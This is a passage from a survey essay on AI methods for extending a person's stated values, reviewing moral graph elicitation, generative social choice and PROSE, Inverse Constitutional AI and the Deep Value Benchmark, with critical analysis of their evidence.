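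Klingefjord and colleagues present MGE as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for acting on what people would want after reflection. They object that an AI that observes people and simulates their wishes treats them as black boxes, that its picture of what they want would be opaque, and that a mistake in it could have consequences nobody foresaw. A moral graph is made of cards that people can read, and an auditor can trace a winning value back to the interviews behind it, or a model's bad answer to the card and context that led to it.

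This is a good argument for showing Marta every item in plain words. It works less well against Yudkowsky, because his machine was supposed to reach conclusions that people could not yet put into words. MGE doesn't attempt this. Its graph contains only values that some participant already holds, and the researchers admit that it may do poorly where no human has become wise. MGE also isn't completely transparent. Anyone can read two cards and the story that connects them, but they can't see why GPT-4 paired them or argued in that direction.

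The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that a much more capable AI could get past the limits of human values by adding values and links of its own, which people or weaker AI systems would then check. This would be extrapolation in the full sense, since the model would write the new value as well as the case for it. The Institute sets three conditions. The AI must not be able to produce good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary moves, people must still be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre result.

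The trial shows that people agree about stories of claimed gains in wisdom. The researchers believe it also shows that people can judge those claims, but agreement alone doesn't show this. Testing whether people can check the reasoning would require including stories with bad arguments and counting how many they reject.

The last condition matters even for a modest system. Marta might agree to move from telling friends the truth to warning them once, then to warning them only when they ask, and then to keeping her opinions to herself. Each step gives her friends a little more freedom, but she would have rejected the last value if she had seen it first. PageRank also relies on chains like this. Klingefjord and colleagues found that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step, and they called for more research. A system that proposes several steps should therefore show Marta the final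 value beside her original one, as well as beside the previous step.

### What followed

In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second, global run with 100 questions instead of three, and the 2024 paper mentions work on a larger moral graph. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to train an open model on synthetic data and have crowd workers evaluate it. The institute produced such a model, WiseLLaMa-8B, and 78 people rated its answers. But a stronger language model had written the values for its training data, so the ratings are not evidence about cards from human interviews. The institute's posts up to February 2026 cover economic mechanisms, institutions and the character of models, and none of their titles announces a second trial of the moral graph.

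The main successor is a research programme set out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that society should jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. Rankings of preferences don't record why someone prefers an option, and free text can contain anything, including slogans. The paper instead recommends "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value and what counts as an improvement on one, without fixing which values people should hold. It uses values cards and the moral graph as its worked example but reports no new trial of them.

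The paper proposes a "value-stewardship agent" that would help a user work out what they care about and then act on it, which is close to the task of extending Marta's list. If someone says they are interested in healthy living, the agent might ask whether they want vitality and joy in movement or better results on medical tests. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

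They also warn that after a long conversation it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted from a model. They raise this as an objection to free text, but it also applies to the interviews for values cards. GPT-4 asked the woman who opposed abortion whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She replied that it did, in almost the same words. GPT-4 supplied most of her answer, so it is weaker evidence about her than it appears.

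Edelman and colleagues leave open how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation. In an interview about the work (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman says people often welcome a wiser value, as when someone new to hiring learns from a mentor, but nobody who likes vanilla wants a wiser taste in ice cream. He suggests that a model could raise edge cases, such as a moment when honesty would be badly tactless, and let the person revise the value. For Marta, the model could ask a question that, unlike the story about astronomy, doesn't include the answer: would she still tell a friend that the bad lease was a mistake if he had already signed it and couldn't get out of it?

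## Writing new opinion statements that people accept as theirs

In the moral graph, every value came from a participant, and GPT-4 wrote only the stories that linked them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had a model write a few short statements to sum up what many people think about a policy. Their experiments test two steps that a system for Marta would need: writing a statement nobody has made, and predicting how a particular person would rate it. Because the statements were meant to sum up a group's views, the experiments don't show whether a model can extend one person's values.

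Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered voters only two options, so a compromise could not win however many people would have preferred it. A language model can add options that nobody listed. It can also use what each voter has written to estimate how that voter would judge the new options.

### The predicting query and the generating query

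Fish and colleagues assume that an algorithm can put two kinds of query to the model. The predicting query takes a person i and a statement α, and returns the rating that the person would give it:

Disc(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

The generating query takes a group S and a number r, and returns a new statement:

Gen(S, r) = argmax over α of the r-th highest uᵢ(α) among the people i in S

Suppose three people would rate one statement 6, 2 and 1, and another 4, 4 and 3. If r is 1, only the highest rating counts, so the query returns the first statement. If r is 3, the lowest rating counts, so it returns the second. Raising r therefore shifts the result from a statement that suits a few people exactly to one that the whole group finds acceptable.

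For a group of one, r can only be 1:

Gen({Marta}, 1) = argmax over α of u(α), where u is Marta's rating

The predicting query doesn't change, and it serves as P(g | S) in the extrapolation formula. The generating query now returns whatever Marta would rate highest. Fish and colleagues ask people how well a statement captures their viewpoint. Without the minimum distance from her stated items, Marta would therefore probably give her highest rating to a complete, well-written summary of her own list.

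### Sharing out the statements

When five statements must represent 100 people, each statement represents 20 of them. The process searches for the statement with the best possible 20th-highest rating and adds it to the slate. It then removes the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for that statement and repeats these steps with the remaining people.

Here is a smaller case with invented ratings. Ten people need two statements, so each statement stands for five of them.

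| Statement | Rating from the six who warn once | Rating from the four who keep arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a friend once, then leave it. | 6 | 1 |
| Keep arguing until your friend listens. | 1 | 6 |
| Friends should be honest with each other. | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, the fifth-highest rating is 6 for warning once, 1 for arguing and 3 for honesty. The process picks the statement about warning once and removes five of the six people who believe in it. The sixth is left with the four who believe in continuing to argue. The next statement has to suit all five, and the platitude about honesty wins because its lowest rating is 3, while the other statements' lowest is 1. The four end up with it even though they would all have given another statement the highest rating.

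This slate still satisfies balanced justified representation, the guarantee that Fish and colleagues prove for the process. Each statement represents an equal share of the people. Under the guarantee, no group large enough to claim its own statement can name one that all its members would rate at or above some level while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. Here, such a group needs at least five people. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has written yet, which a vote on a fixed list cannot do. But it protects large groups that agree, and an individual may still get a statement that fits badly.

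The proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. A prompt can also hold only a limited number of people's answers, but Fish and colleagues show that a random sample is enough if people's preferences are not arbitrarily complicated. The size of the sample doesn't depend on the size of the population.

### How GPT-4o answers the queries

In August 2024, 100 US residents answered four open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained each rating. GPT-4o had written the statements without seeing their answers. The median participant took 26 minutes.

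For the predicting query, GPT-4o receives one participant's answers, ratings and explanations, and predicts that participant's rating of another statement. It assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 6, and the query returns the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities.

To test this, the researchers hid one of each participant's five ratings at a time and had the model predict it, which gave 500 predictions. The mean error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did nearly as well when the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement (83.3%), so its accuracy did not come only from differences in how popular the statements were.

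This is good evidence that a model can predict what an individual will endorse, because the hidden ratings came from the participants themselves. But abortion is a fairly easy subject, since anyone who knew only whether a participant wanted abortion to be legal could order many of the pairs correctly. Fish and colleagues compare the model with a constant guess, which gets 50%, not with a guess based on that one fact. Marta's views on friendship probably don't follow from any single fact about her.

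The generating query was harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's views in one prompt, it wrote statements that hardly responded to r. It was bad at finding people who could agree, but good at writing for a group that somebody else had picked. So the researchers split the work:

1. GPT-4o summarises each participant's answers as bullet points.
2. A program picks 50 bullet points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each fits each participant.
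3. The program uses these ratings to group people with similar views. Some groups have 20 members, and others only five or ten.
4. GPT-4o lists what a group agrees and disagrees about, then writes a statement in the first person, aiming to please its least satisfied member.
5. The predicting query scores the statements from all the groups, and the best one goes on the slate.

Under the prompt for the fourth step, GPT-4o should include a view that most of a group hold and the rest haven't mentioned, as long as the rest could reasonably be expected to agree. That part of the statement is new for the members who never mentioned it. Marta has no group to supply such additions, though people with lists similar to hers could serve as one.

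### When the model grades its own statements

To test the generating query, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four from the 100 participants and had GPT-4o write statements for each group. They compared these with the members' own statements. By the reported figures, participants preferred a generated statement to one by a random peer 74.5% of the time. In 61.1% of cases, a generated statement's lowest rating was higher than the lowest rating of any of the four human statements, compared with 20% expected by chance. With the best of four generated statements, the figure was 79.0%.

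The 100 participants never saw the generated statements. As Fish and colleagues say plainly, all the ratings are GPT-4o's predictions. This makes the 74.5% much weaker evidence than the 86.7%, which the researchers checked against real ratings.

The procedure is circular because GPT-4o both writes the statements and grades them. If it overestimates how much people like a certain kind of sentence, it can write that kind of sentence and then give it a high score. The 79.0% figure is more vulnerable to this error than the 74.5% figure, because the predicting query both chose the best of the four statements and supplied its score. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also favours statements that the scorer happens to overrate.

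The accuracy test doesn't rule out this bias. GPT-4o wrote all five example statements, so the test didn't measure whether the model can fairly compare its own prose with a participant's. The comparison with a random peer is also easy to win, because on abortion the peer may well hold the opposite view.

Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of whether a text represents someone. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people and language models rated how well summaries represented a person's written opinion. Their ratings correlated at only about 0.30 to 0.35, even though this was one of the questions on which they agreed most. Fish and colleagues' model had more information, including four of each person's own ratings. For Marta, this suggests collecting her real verdicts on a few generated items before trusting any predictions about the rest.

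### The check on 100 new people

The final slate had three very similar statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it in most cases, and one that disapproved of abortion as birth control but accepted it in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. The last statement doesn't address other circumstances. It came from the fifth round, when the process had to satisfy everyone who was left.

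The researchers then recruited 100 new US residents to rate these five statements, mixed with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. A program used the ratings to assign 20 people to each statement on a slate, maximizing the average rating. On the main slate, 54 people had rated their assigned statement "exceptionally", 30 had rated it "excellently", and only one had rated it below "well".

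These 84 people gave real ratings, so the result avoids the circularity. But none of them had supplied the words the slate was based on, so the result shows that the slate fits the US population, not that the original participants would recognise their own views in it. The program also used the ratings to assign each person a statement, so most people's results reflect one of their favourites among the five.

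A high score from strangers is slightly worrying for a system that writes values for an individual, because it suggests generic appeal. For example, millions of people would accept the slate's statement that abortion should be legal and that the decision belongs to a woman and her doctor.

The single prompt did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two grades. The full process was better at every level of the scale, but most of the 84 would probably have been satisfied without it.

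Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that people may approve of generated statements because the statements are vague enough to hide disagreement. Asking raters how well a statement captures their view provides some protection, since a vague statement should score badly. The 84% figure comes from new raters, but Lazar and Manuali treat it as participants approving restatements of their own input. They also say that the other 16% saw a significant divergence from that input, though 15 of those 16 percentage points were raters who still chose "well" or "very well".

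Their objection that the method treats preferences as fixed is stronger. The method extrapolates from one survey and gives nobody a chance to reconsider. Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard that would at least return the decision to people. Participants would vote on the slate alongside each other's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a breach of the guarantee.

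### What errors do to the guarantee

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel subtitled "The Next Generation", drop the assumption of perfect answers. They also limit the total number of words on the slate instead of the number of statements, so that a tenth of the people control a tenth of the words. Four terms describe the model's errors:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can differ from the true one.
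- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement wins. If the best statement would win 20 people and the model's wins 16, γ is 0.8.
- δ is how far the supporters' ratings can fall short of the level requested.
- μ covers length. GPT-4o tends to write less than the word limit allows, so it can miss good statements that are longer. If it finds the best statement only among those up to 80% of the limit, μ is 0.8.

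With these errors, the process still rules out complaints from groups 1/(γμ) times the normal size whose assigned statements fall short by more than 2β + δ. The prediction error β counts twice because the model can underrate the better statement and overrate the assigned one. If γ and μ are both 0.8, and β and δ are both 1, a group that normally needs 20 people needs 32, and its members' assigned statements must fall short by more than three points.

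That is a weak guarantee on a six-point scale. β also limits the worst error, so it must be larger than the mean error, which was 0.93 in the abortion study. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the loss of 2β + δ in the worst case. The process did much better in their simulations, so the formula is more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting results.

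### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built the process into a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). It needs only some text from each person, with no survey or example ratings. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's comments on the voting website Pol.is about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky.

GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, which is the problem of platitudes again. PROSE therefore asks for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement is how far the person would agree with the statement, and specificity is how many details from the person's own text appear in it. In the experiments, the final score was:

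score = agreement − (6 − specificity)/5

A platitude rated 6 for agreement and 1 for specificity drops to 5. But this correction would also lower the score of a new value. The item about warning a friend once repeats none of Marta's details, so it would lose the same full point as "I want to treat the people around me with respect". If the model rated it 5 for agreement, it would score 4, below the platitude. The correction makes sense for a summary, but a system for extrapolation should instead subtract how much people in general would agree.

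Nobody asked the reviewers or the people of Bowling Green what they thought of the results. Boehmer and colleagues recognised that PROSE's own scorer would favour PROSE, which had picked statements to please it, so they used a separate GPT-4o prompt that reasons in steps before giving a score from 1 to 6. These are the average scores for PROSE and for two simpler methods:

| Source of the opinions | PROSE | One prompt with everyone's text | One prompt with only the topic |
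|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE also beat two other methods, one that grouped people by similarity and one that limited the number of statements instead of the words. Its lead was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On the scorer's scale, 3 means a statement captures most of a person's details with some omissions or contradictions, and 4 means about two-thirds with few contradictions. PROSE's scores are respectable for a slate with only two words per drug reviewer and four per Bowling Green resident, though one statement on the first birth control slate is just the word "Disappointing," with no reason given.

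The last column roughly measures generic appeal, because GPT-4o wrote those statements without seeing anyone's text. In three of the four cases, PROSE led by 0.84 to 1.10 points, so people's own words made a real difference to the score. For the obesity drug, it led by only 0.24, which could be due to chance. An experiment on personal values should include the same comparison, since a model may guess much of what people value from the topic alone.

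A second prompt reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Boehmer and colleagues checked both scorers against the real votes of 51 Pol.is users. For 84% of users, each scorer gave higher average marks to comments that user had voted for than to comments they had voted against. The two scorers differed in how strongly they separated each user's votes, with a correlation of 0.13 between them.

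But people wrote those Pol.is comments, so the check doesn't show whether both scorers overrate GPT-4o's prose. If they do, all the scores could be too high. The comparison between PROSE and the other methods should be less affected, since GPT-4o wrote all the slates and they should benefit equally. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. A newer model would probably predict ratings better, but researchers would still need to check its predictions against ratings from people who had read the statements.

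### Work since PROSE

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the writing process by treating the choice of each next word as a decision for the whole group. This method has no added benefit when the group is only one person.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler generating query, in which the model only has to produce random samples from a fixed source, such as its replies to one prompt, instead of finding the best statement. The aim is a single statement that no sizeable group strongly rejects. For example, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The algorithm draws many statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes that person's least favourite of the remaining statements, until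 one is left.

For Marta alone, this means generating a batch of items and letting her choose. If the model writes 30 at random, there is about a 96% chance that her favourite will be among the 10% of its possible output that she would like best. Her choices replace the model's predictions, so the model no longer grades its own output. But reading 30 items takes effort, and her favourite could still be a platitude or a paraphrase unless the designer filters those out first.

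In experiments where ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of imaginary people, asking a model directly for a common-ground statement worked well. But this approach did much worse than the sampling algorithm when the model was poorly matched to the population.

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. They consider generating queries too slow for this, because each one takes many model calls, and PROSE needed 31 to 65 minutes to produce a slate. Their system instead predicts roughly what each simulated person would say, selects a few who together represent the rest, and asks only those.

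They define a "fidelity gap", the distance between a simulated person's answer and the answer the real person would most want. Their proofs show how the guarantee weakens as this gap grows. But measuring the gap requires the real people's preferences, which they didn't have. They therefore assumed the gap was zero in their experiments and tested only how well the selected answers represent the other simulations.

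On that test, their method beat random selection and a standard grouping method, but it succeeded less often as the number of selected people rose from three to ten. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest this is because a larger selection has to represent smaller groups, which are more sensitive to prediction errors. If they are right, a single person like Marta is the hardest case, because nobody else's ratings can make up for a wrong prediction about her.

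## Turning past choices into written principles

People leave a record of statements and of choices, such as which of two chatbot replies they liked better. A model can try to write down the principles behind those choices. These principles are generated items, because the person has never stated them, and they also apply to cases the person has not yet faced.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for this. It reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgements and searches for the constitution that best reproduces them:

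ĉ = argmax agreement(p, p_M(c)) over all c, subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p denotes the person's choices, and p_M(c) the choices model M makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and n is the maximum number of principles in the constitution. The formula does not measure whether the person endorses the principles.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

1. A language model reads one pair of texts and the person's choice, and proposes rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". One of the two standard prompts tells the model that the person was picking out bad texts, so that it also proposes unflattering rules.
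2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. The model applies each remaining rule to every pair. It reports which text the rule favours, or that the rule isn't relevant.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

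A model then tests the constitution by using it to pick a text from each pair, without seeing the person's choices. Nearly all the tests used chatbot replies, so they show whether a model can write principles that predict which replies people like, which is a small part of what someone like Marta values.

The best evidence comes from AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. GPT-4o wrote principles from 65 majority choices and used them to predict 65 held-out ones. It matched 68% with the principles and 73% without them, so the principles didn't help when people's choices already fit the model's own preferences. When every choice was reversed, it matched 66% with principles and 27% without them. Picking principles at random, instead of testing and filtering them, lowered agreement on the reversed choices to 41%, so the model's untested guesses explained those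 choices poorly.

The results for individuals are much weaker. Findeis and colleagues picked two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, because their preferences differed. GPT-4o wrote three principles for each user.

| Principles the model followed | Agreement with user A (12 choices) | Agreement with user B (9 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| The user's own | 93.1% | 94.4% |
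| The other user's | 83.3% | 79.6% |

Their own principles gained user A about one extra choice on average, and user B about half a choice. There were too few choices to hold any out, so the model had seen all of them when it wrote the principles.

Some of the principles also describe what the users happened to ask about. One for user A favours the reply that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", while several for user B are about how a story should end. The prompt called for specific rules like these. A rule about the Beatles doesn't help predict someone else's taste in stories, so the table doesn't show that the two users have different values.

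For groups, the researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations between 21 models and people from many countries. One group, born in the same region, liked Mistral-7b more than other people did, and a group from another region especially disliked Llama-2-7b. Principles raised agreement from 58% to 77% for the first group and from 57% to 61% for the second. The principles suggested that the first group wanted concise answers and the second wanted more detail. Again, the researchers did not test the principles on held-out choices. They also used only pairs in which the first group had preferred Mistral, so any trait that distinguished Mistral's answers would seem to explain the choices.

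### Four choices that fit two principles

Suppose Marta compares pairs of replies to questions she has asked a chatbot. She has judged the first four pairs but not the fifth.

| Marta's question | Honest reply | Comforting reply | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is my poem any good? | No, it's flat. | It has real warmth, and your friends will love it. | Honest |
| Was I rude at dinner? | Yes, a little. | Everyone was tired, and I'm sure nobody noticed. | Honest |
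| Did my talk go badly? | Yes, you lost the room. | Talks are hard, and every speaker has days like that. | Honest |
| Is my plan realistic? | No. | With your energy, anything could happen. | Honest |
| Will my knee heal fully? | Probably not. You should walk normally by spring, but running may always hurt. | Of course it will! | ? |

"I prefer honest answers" and "I prefer short answers" both predict all four choices correctly, because each honest reply is also the shorter one. Inverse Constitutional AI would give both principles the same score. But they predict different choices in the knee case, where the honest reply is longer.

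Probability theory gives the same result. Write H for the honesty principle, B for the brevity principle and D for the four choices:

P(H | D) / P(B | D) = [P(H) / P(B)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | B)]

Both principles predict the four choices equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and Marta's choices do not change the odds between them. A hundred more pairs of the same kind would not change the odds either. The model's choice between the two principles therefore depends on its prior assumptions, which may include its own preferences.

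Marta's first stated item, that she wants the truth even when it hurts, makes honesty the better guess, but the model could have written that principle from her list alone, so the four choices add nothing. The pair about the knee would add a lot. If the two principles are equally likely and Marta always follows the true one, asking her about that pair has an expected information gain of one bit, while asking about another pair like the first four has none.

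Honesty and brevity aren't the only principles that could explain her choices. She may prefer replies that begin with "yes" or "no", as all four of her choices do, or she may dislike being soothed. Some principles will also fit by chance. If 100 unrelated principles each favoured a reply at random in every pair, about six would match all four choices.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution that performs well is rarely the only one that does, and that a good fit cannot prove that the person used its principles. Their software displays a warning about this each time it produces a constitution.

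### Values and surface features

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models attribute a user's choices to a value or to a surface feature when both explain the choices equally well. In the examples given to the model, an invented user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is just and writes informally. The test question then swaps the writing styles. A model that attributes the earlier choices to the value will predict that the user picks the harmless, informal assistant, while a model that attributes them to style will predict the just, formal one.

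The researchers used 11 values. Six were moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity and justice, and five came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o suggested the surface preferences, and the researchers kept the 20 that were shallow, evenly balanced and widely applicable, based on crowd workers' ratings. They combined these with eight settings, including healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question.

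Three studies with people checked the materials. In one, raters correctly distinguished deep values from shallow preferences about 90% of the time for the final selection, excluding neutral ratings. In another, participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted which of two options the user would choose, picking the intended one in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, participants learned which value and style each option should express and matched these descriptions to the options in 98% of 210 trials. The texts therefore convey the values. But participants in the last two studies already knew the values, so the results don't show how well people would infer a value from the examples.

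The measure is the deep value generalization rate (DVGR):

DVGR = (number of questions on which the model picks the option with the preferred value) / (number of questions)

A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5. Nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. In follow-up tests, the researchers asked the models to reason in steps before answering, or told them outright to generalise the value.

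| Model, from highest to lowest standard score | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Reasoning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
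| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model scored higher. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, apparently because it often focused on the surface features. Among the values, tradition scored highest, at 0.51, and self-improvement and fidelity, the duty closest to honesty, scored lowest.

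The user is invented, and the examples support the value and the surface feature equally, so no answer about this user is correct and the low scores aren't exactly mistakes. A model that favored neither explanation would score about 0.5. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation models default to when the evidence fits both, and these models mostly defaulted to the surface feature. However, they scored well below 0.5 even when the prompt told them to follow the value. They did well on the validation tasks, where the prompt named the values, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to infer which value explains a set of choices.

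This suggests that a model generating items from a few examples might conclude that Marta prefers short answers when she actually cares about honesty. In real data, the shorter answer would rarely be the more honest one every time, but with only four or five choices it easily could be. More examples help only if they distinguish between the possible explanations. In the benchmark they never did, and models scored 0.30 with 40 examples and 0.31 with five. A system for Marta should therefore choose varied pairs rather than just collect more of them.

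These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better assumptions. The benchmark also requires a prediction rather than a written value. A model that has to describe what Marta values may ignore the length of the replies, because it would be odd to call brevity a value.

### Adding people's reasons

Marta could also say why she preferred a reply. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset of choices with written reasons. Someone tells a chatbot "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both replies politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer reply, and wrote that the other sounded snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. Without that written reason, the choice would look like a preference for detail.

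Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such reasons. A model rewrites each one as a general principle, a program groups similar principles, and a model summarises the most central ones in each group. The program then scores the summaries by how well they predict the choices. Half of the final constitution comes from this process, and the other half comes from statements about how AI should behave in general, which PRISM participants wrote before talking to any of the models. Bell and colleagues added the statements because people rarely get to choose between a safe reply and a harmful one when the models are already fairly safe.

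Fifty-one participants compared a ten-principle constitution from this method with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For themselves, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the other. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new one higher, 2 rated the other higher, and 6 rated them equally. But when another 50 people rated single principles without knowing the rest of the list, they showed no clear preference. Their average personal agreement on a five-point scale was 4.57 for the Inverse Constitutional AI principles and 4.44 for the new ones.

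Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles work together affects whether people approve of a constitution. Another likely explanation is that hardly anyone would object to a generic principle such as "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", which is on the older method's list, so ratings of single principles have little room to differ. A direct comparison makes people choose one list, even if they might have accepted either.

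The study also gives little evidence that the reasons improved the constitution. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, but those themes were much more common in the general statements than in the reasons for choices. The participants had neither made the original choices nor written the reasons. The researchers call the result a candidate that the people concerned still need to discuss and ratify.

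*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tests the use of individuals' reasons more directly. It uses a Dutch survey in which residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. Someone might support solar panels to protect the environment or to save money, and the points alone don't show which. When the points and the explanation suggested different priorities, the method that combined them gave more weight to the explanation.

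Two evaluators read some of the residents' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as a method that used only the points. Using only the explanations worked almost as well as the combined method. But the evaluators had read those explanations too, they agreed with each other on only 45% of the comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the residents which value mattered more to them.

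Liscio and colleagues propose asking residents, starting with those whose choices and explanations conflict most. In a simulation that used existing labels in place of residents' answers, this order worked about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to ask. Asking about such conflicts still makes sense with one person. If Marta picks the short, honest reply and says she was in a hurry, the system should ask her about that choice before it writes a principle about honesty.

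### When principles conflict

Even a list of correct principles may not determine what Marta would choose, because it doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measure how much this matters. They separate the process into three jobs. One model proposes the principles, a model decides which reply each principle favours, and an "executor" combines those decisions into a choice. The executor can be a language model that reads the whole list, or a simple rule such as a majority vote among the principles.

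Across six models and three datasets, a language model and a majority vote using the same principles made the same choice only 73% of the time. On held-out choices, the language model was right 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. Some of the model's accuracy may not come from the written principles, because the model can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences.

Models also disagree about what a principle means. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer about 81% of the time when it judged the same pairs again. A principle that Marta approves might therefore make another chatbot behave differently, even with the same wording.

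Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with ICAI+, a method that drops weak candidates early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the two became almost equally accurate on held-out choices, at 65.5% and 64.6%. This suggests that clearer principles leave less for the model applying them to fill in. ICAI+ did not make different models agree much more about what a principle means.

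Some values don't show up in single choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider priorities about a whole pattern of decisions, such as equal treatment. Suppose Marta wants to divide her help evenly between two friends over the year. Whether she helps Ana or Ben on Saturday depends on whom she has helped before, so her choices would look inconsistent if recorded without that history. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from such comparisons, however many the person makes.

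A forced choice can also hide conflict between two strongly held values. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a runaway trolley will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. The person's answer may be close to arbitrary, but the record looks as decisive as any other. In their simulations, letting people report that they couldn't decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. If Marta answers "I can't decide," the system could take that as a sign that two of her values conflict.

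### Fitting choices and endorsing principles

The fact that principles reproduce the choices a model used to write them is weak evidence for any claim about them. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the majority vote got 69.5% of those choices right but only 60.7% of held-out ones. The drop could be larger with nine or twelve choices from one person, as in the Chatbot Arena test.

A principle that predicts held-out choices is much less likely to fit by luck, but the person may still not endorse it. In the AlpacaEval test, the constitution that best predicted the held-out choices began with "Select the response that includes redundant information". In a larger test, a rule favouring the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% of those in PRISM. Few people would say they value redundancy. They may want details that tend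 to come with longer replies, or length may sway them in a way they would reject if they noticed it. In either case, the rule describes their choices but would be a poor value to propose to them.

A person can also endorse a principle that predicts their choices badly. Marta, for example, still believes in her daughter's freedom even though she filled in the application form. A principle's fit with past choices is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for endorsement. The same applies to systems that predict survey answers.

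How well people recognise the principles behind their choices seems to depend on the kind of choice. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* estimated how much weight people gave to each feature of the options and compared this with the weights they reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports a weaker link for parents choosing schools, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the weights estimated from their choices and how important they said each feature was. About 16% of their choices would have been different if they had followed their stated weights.

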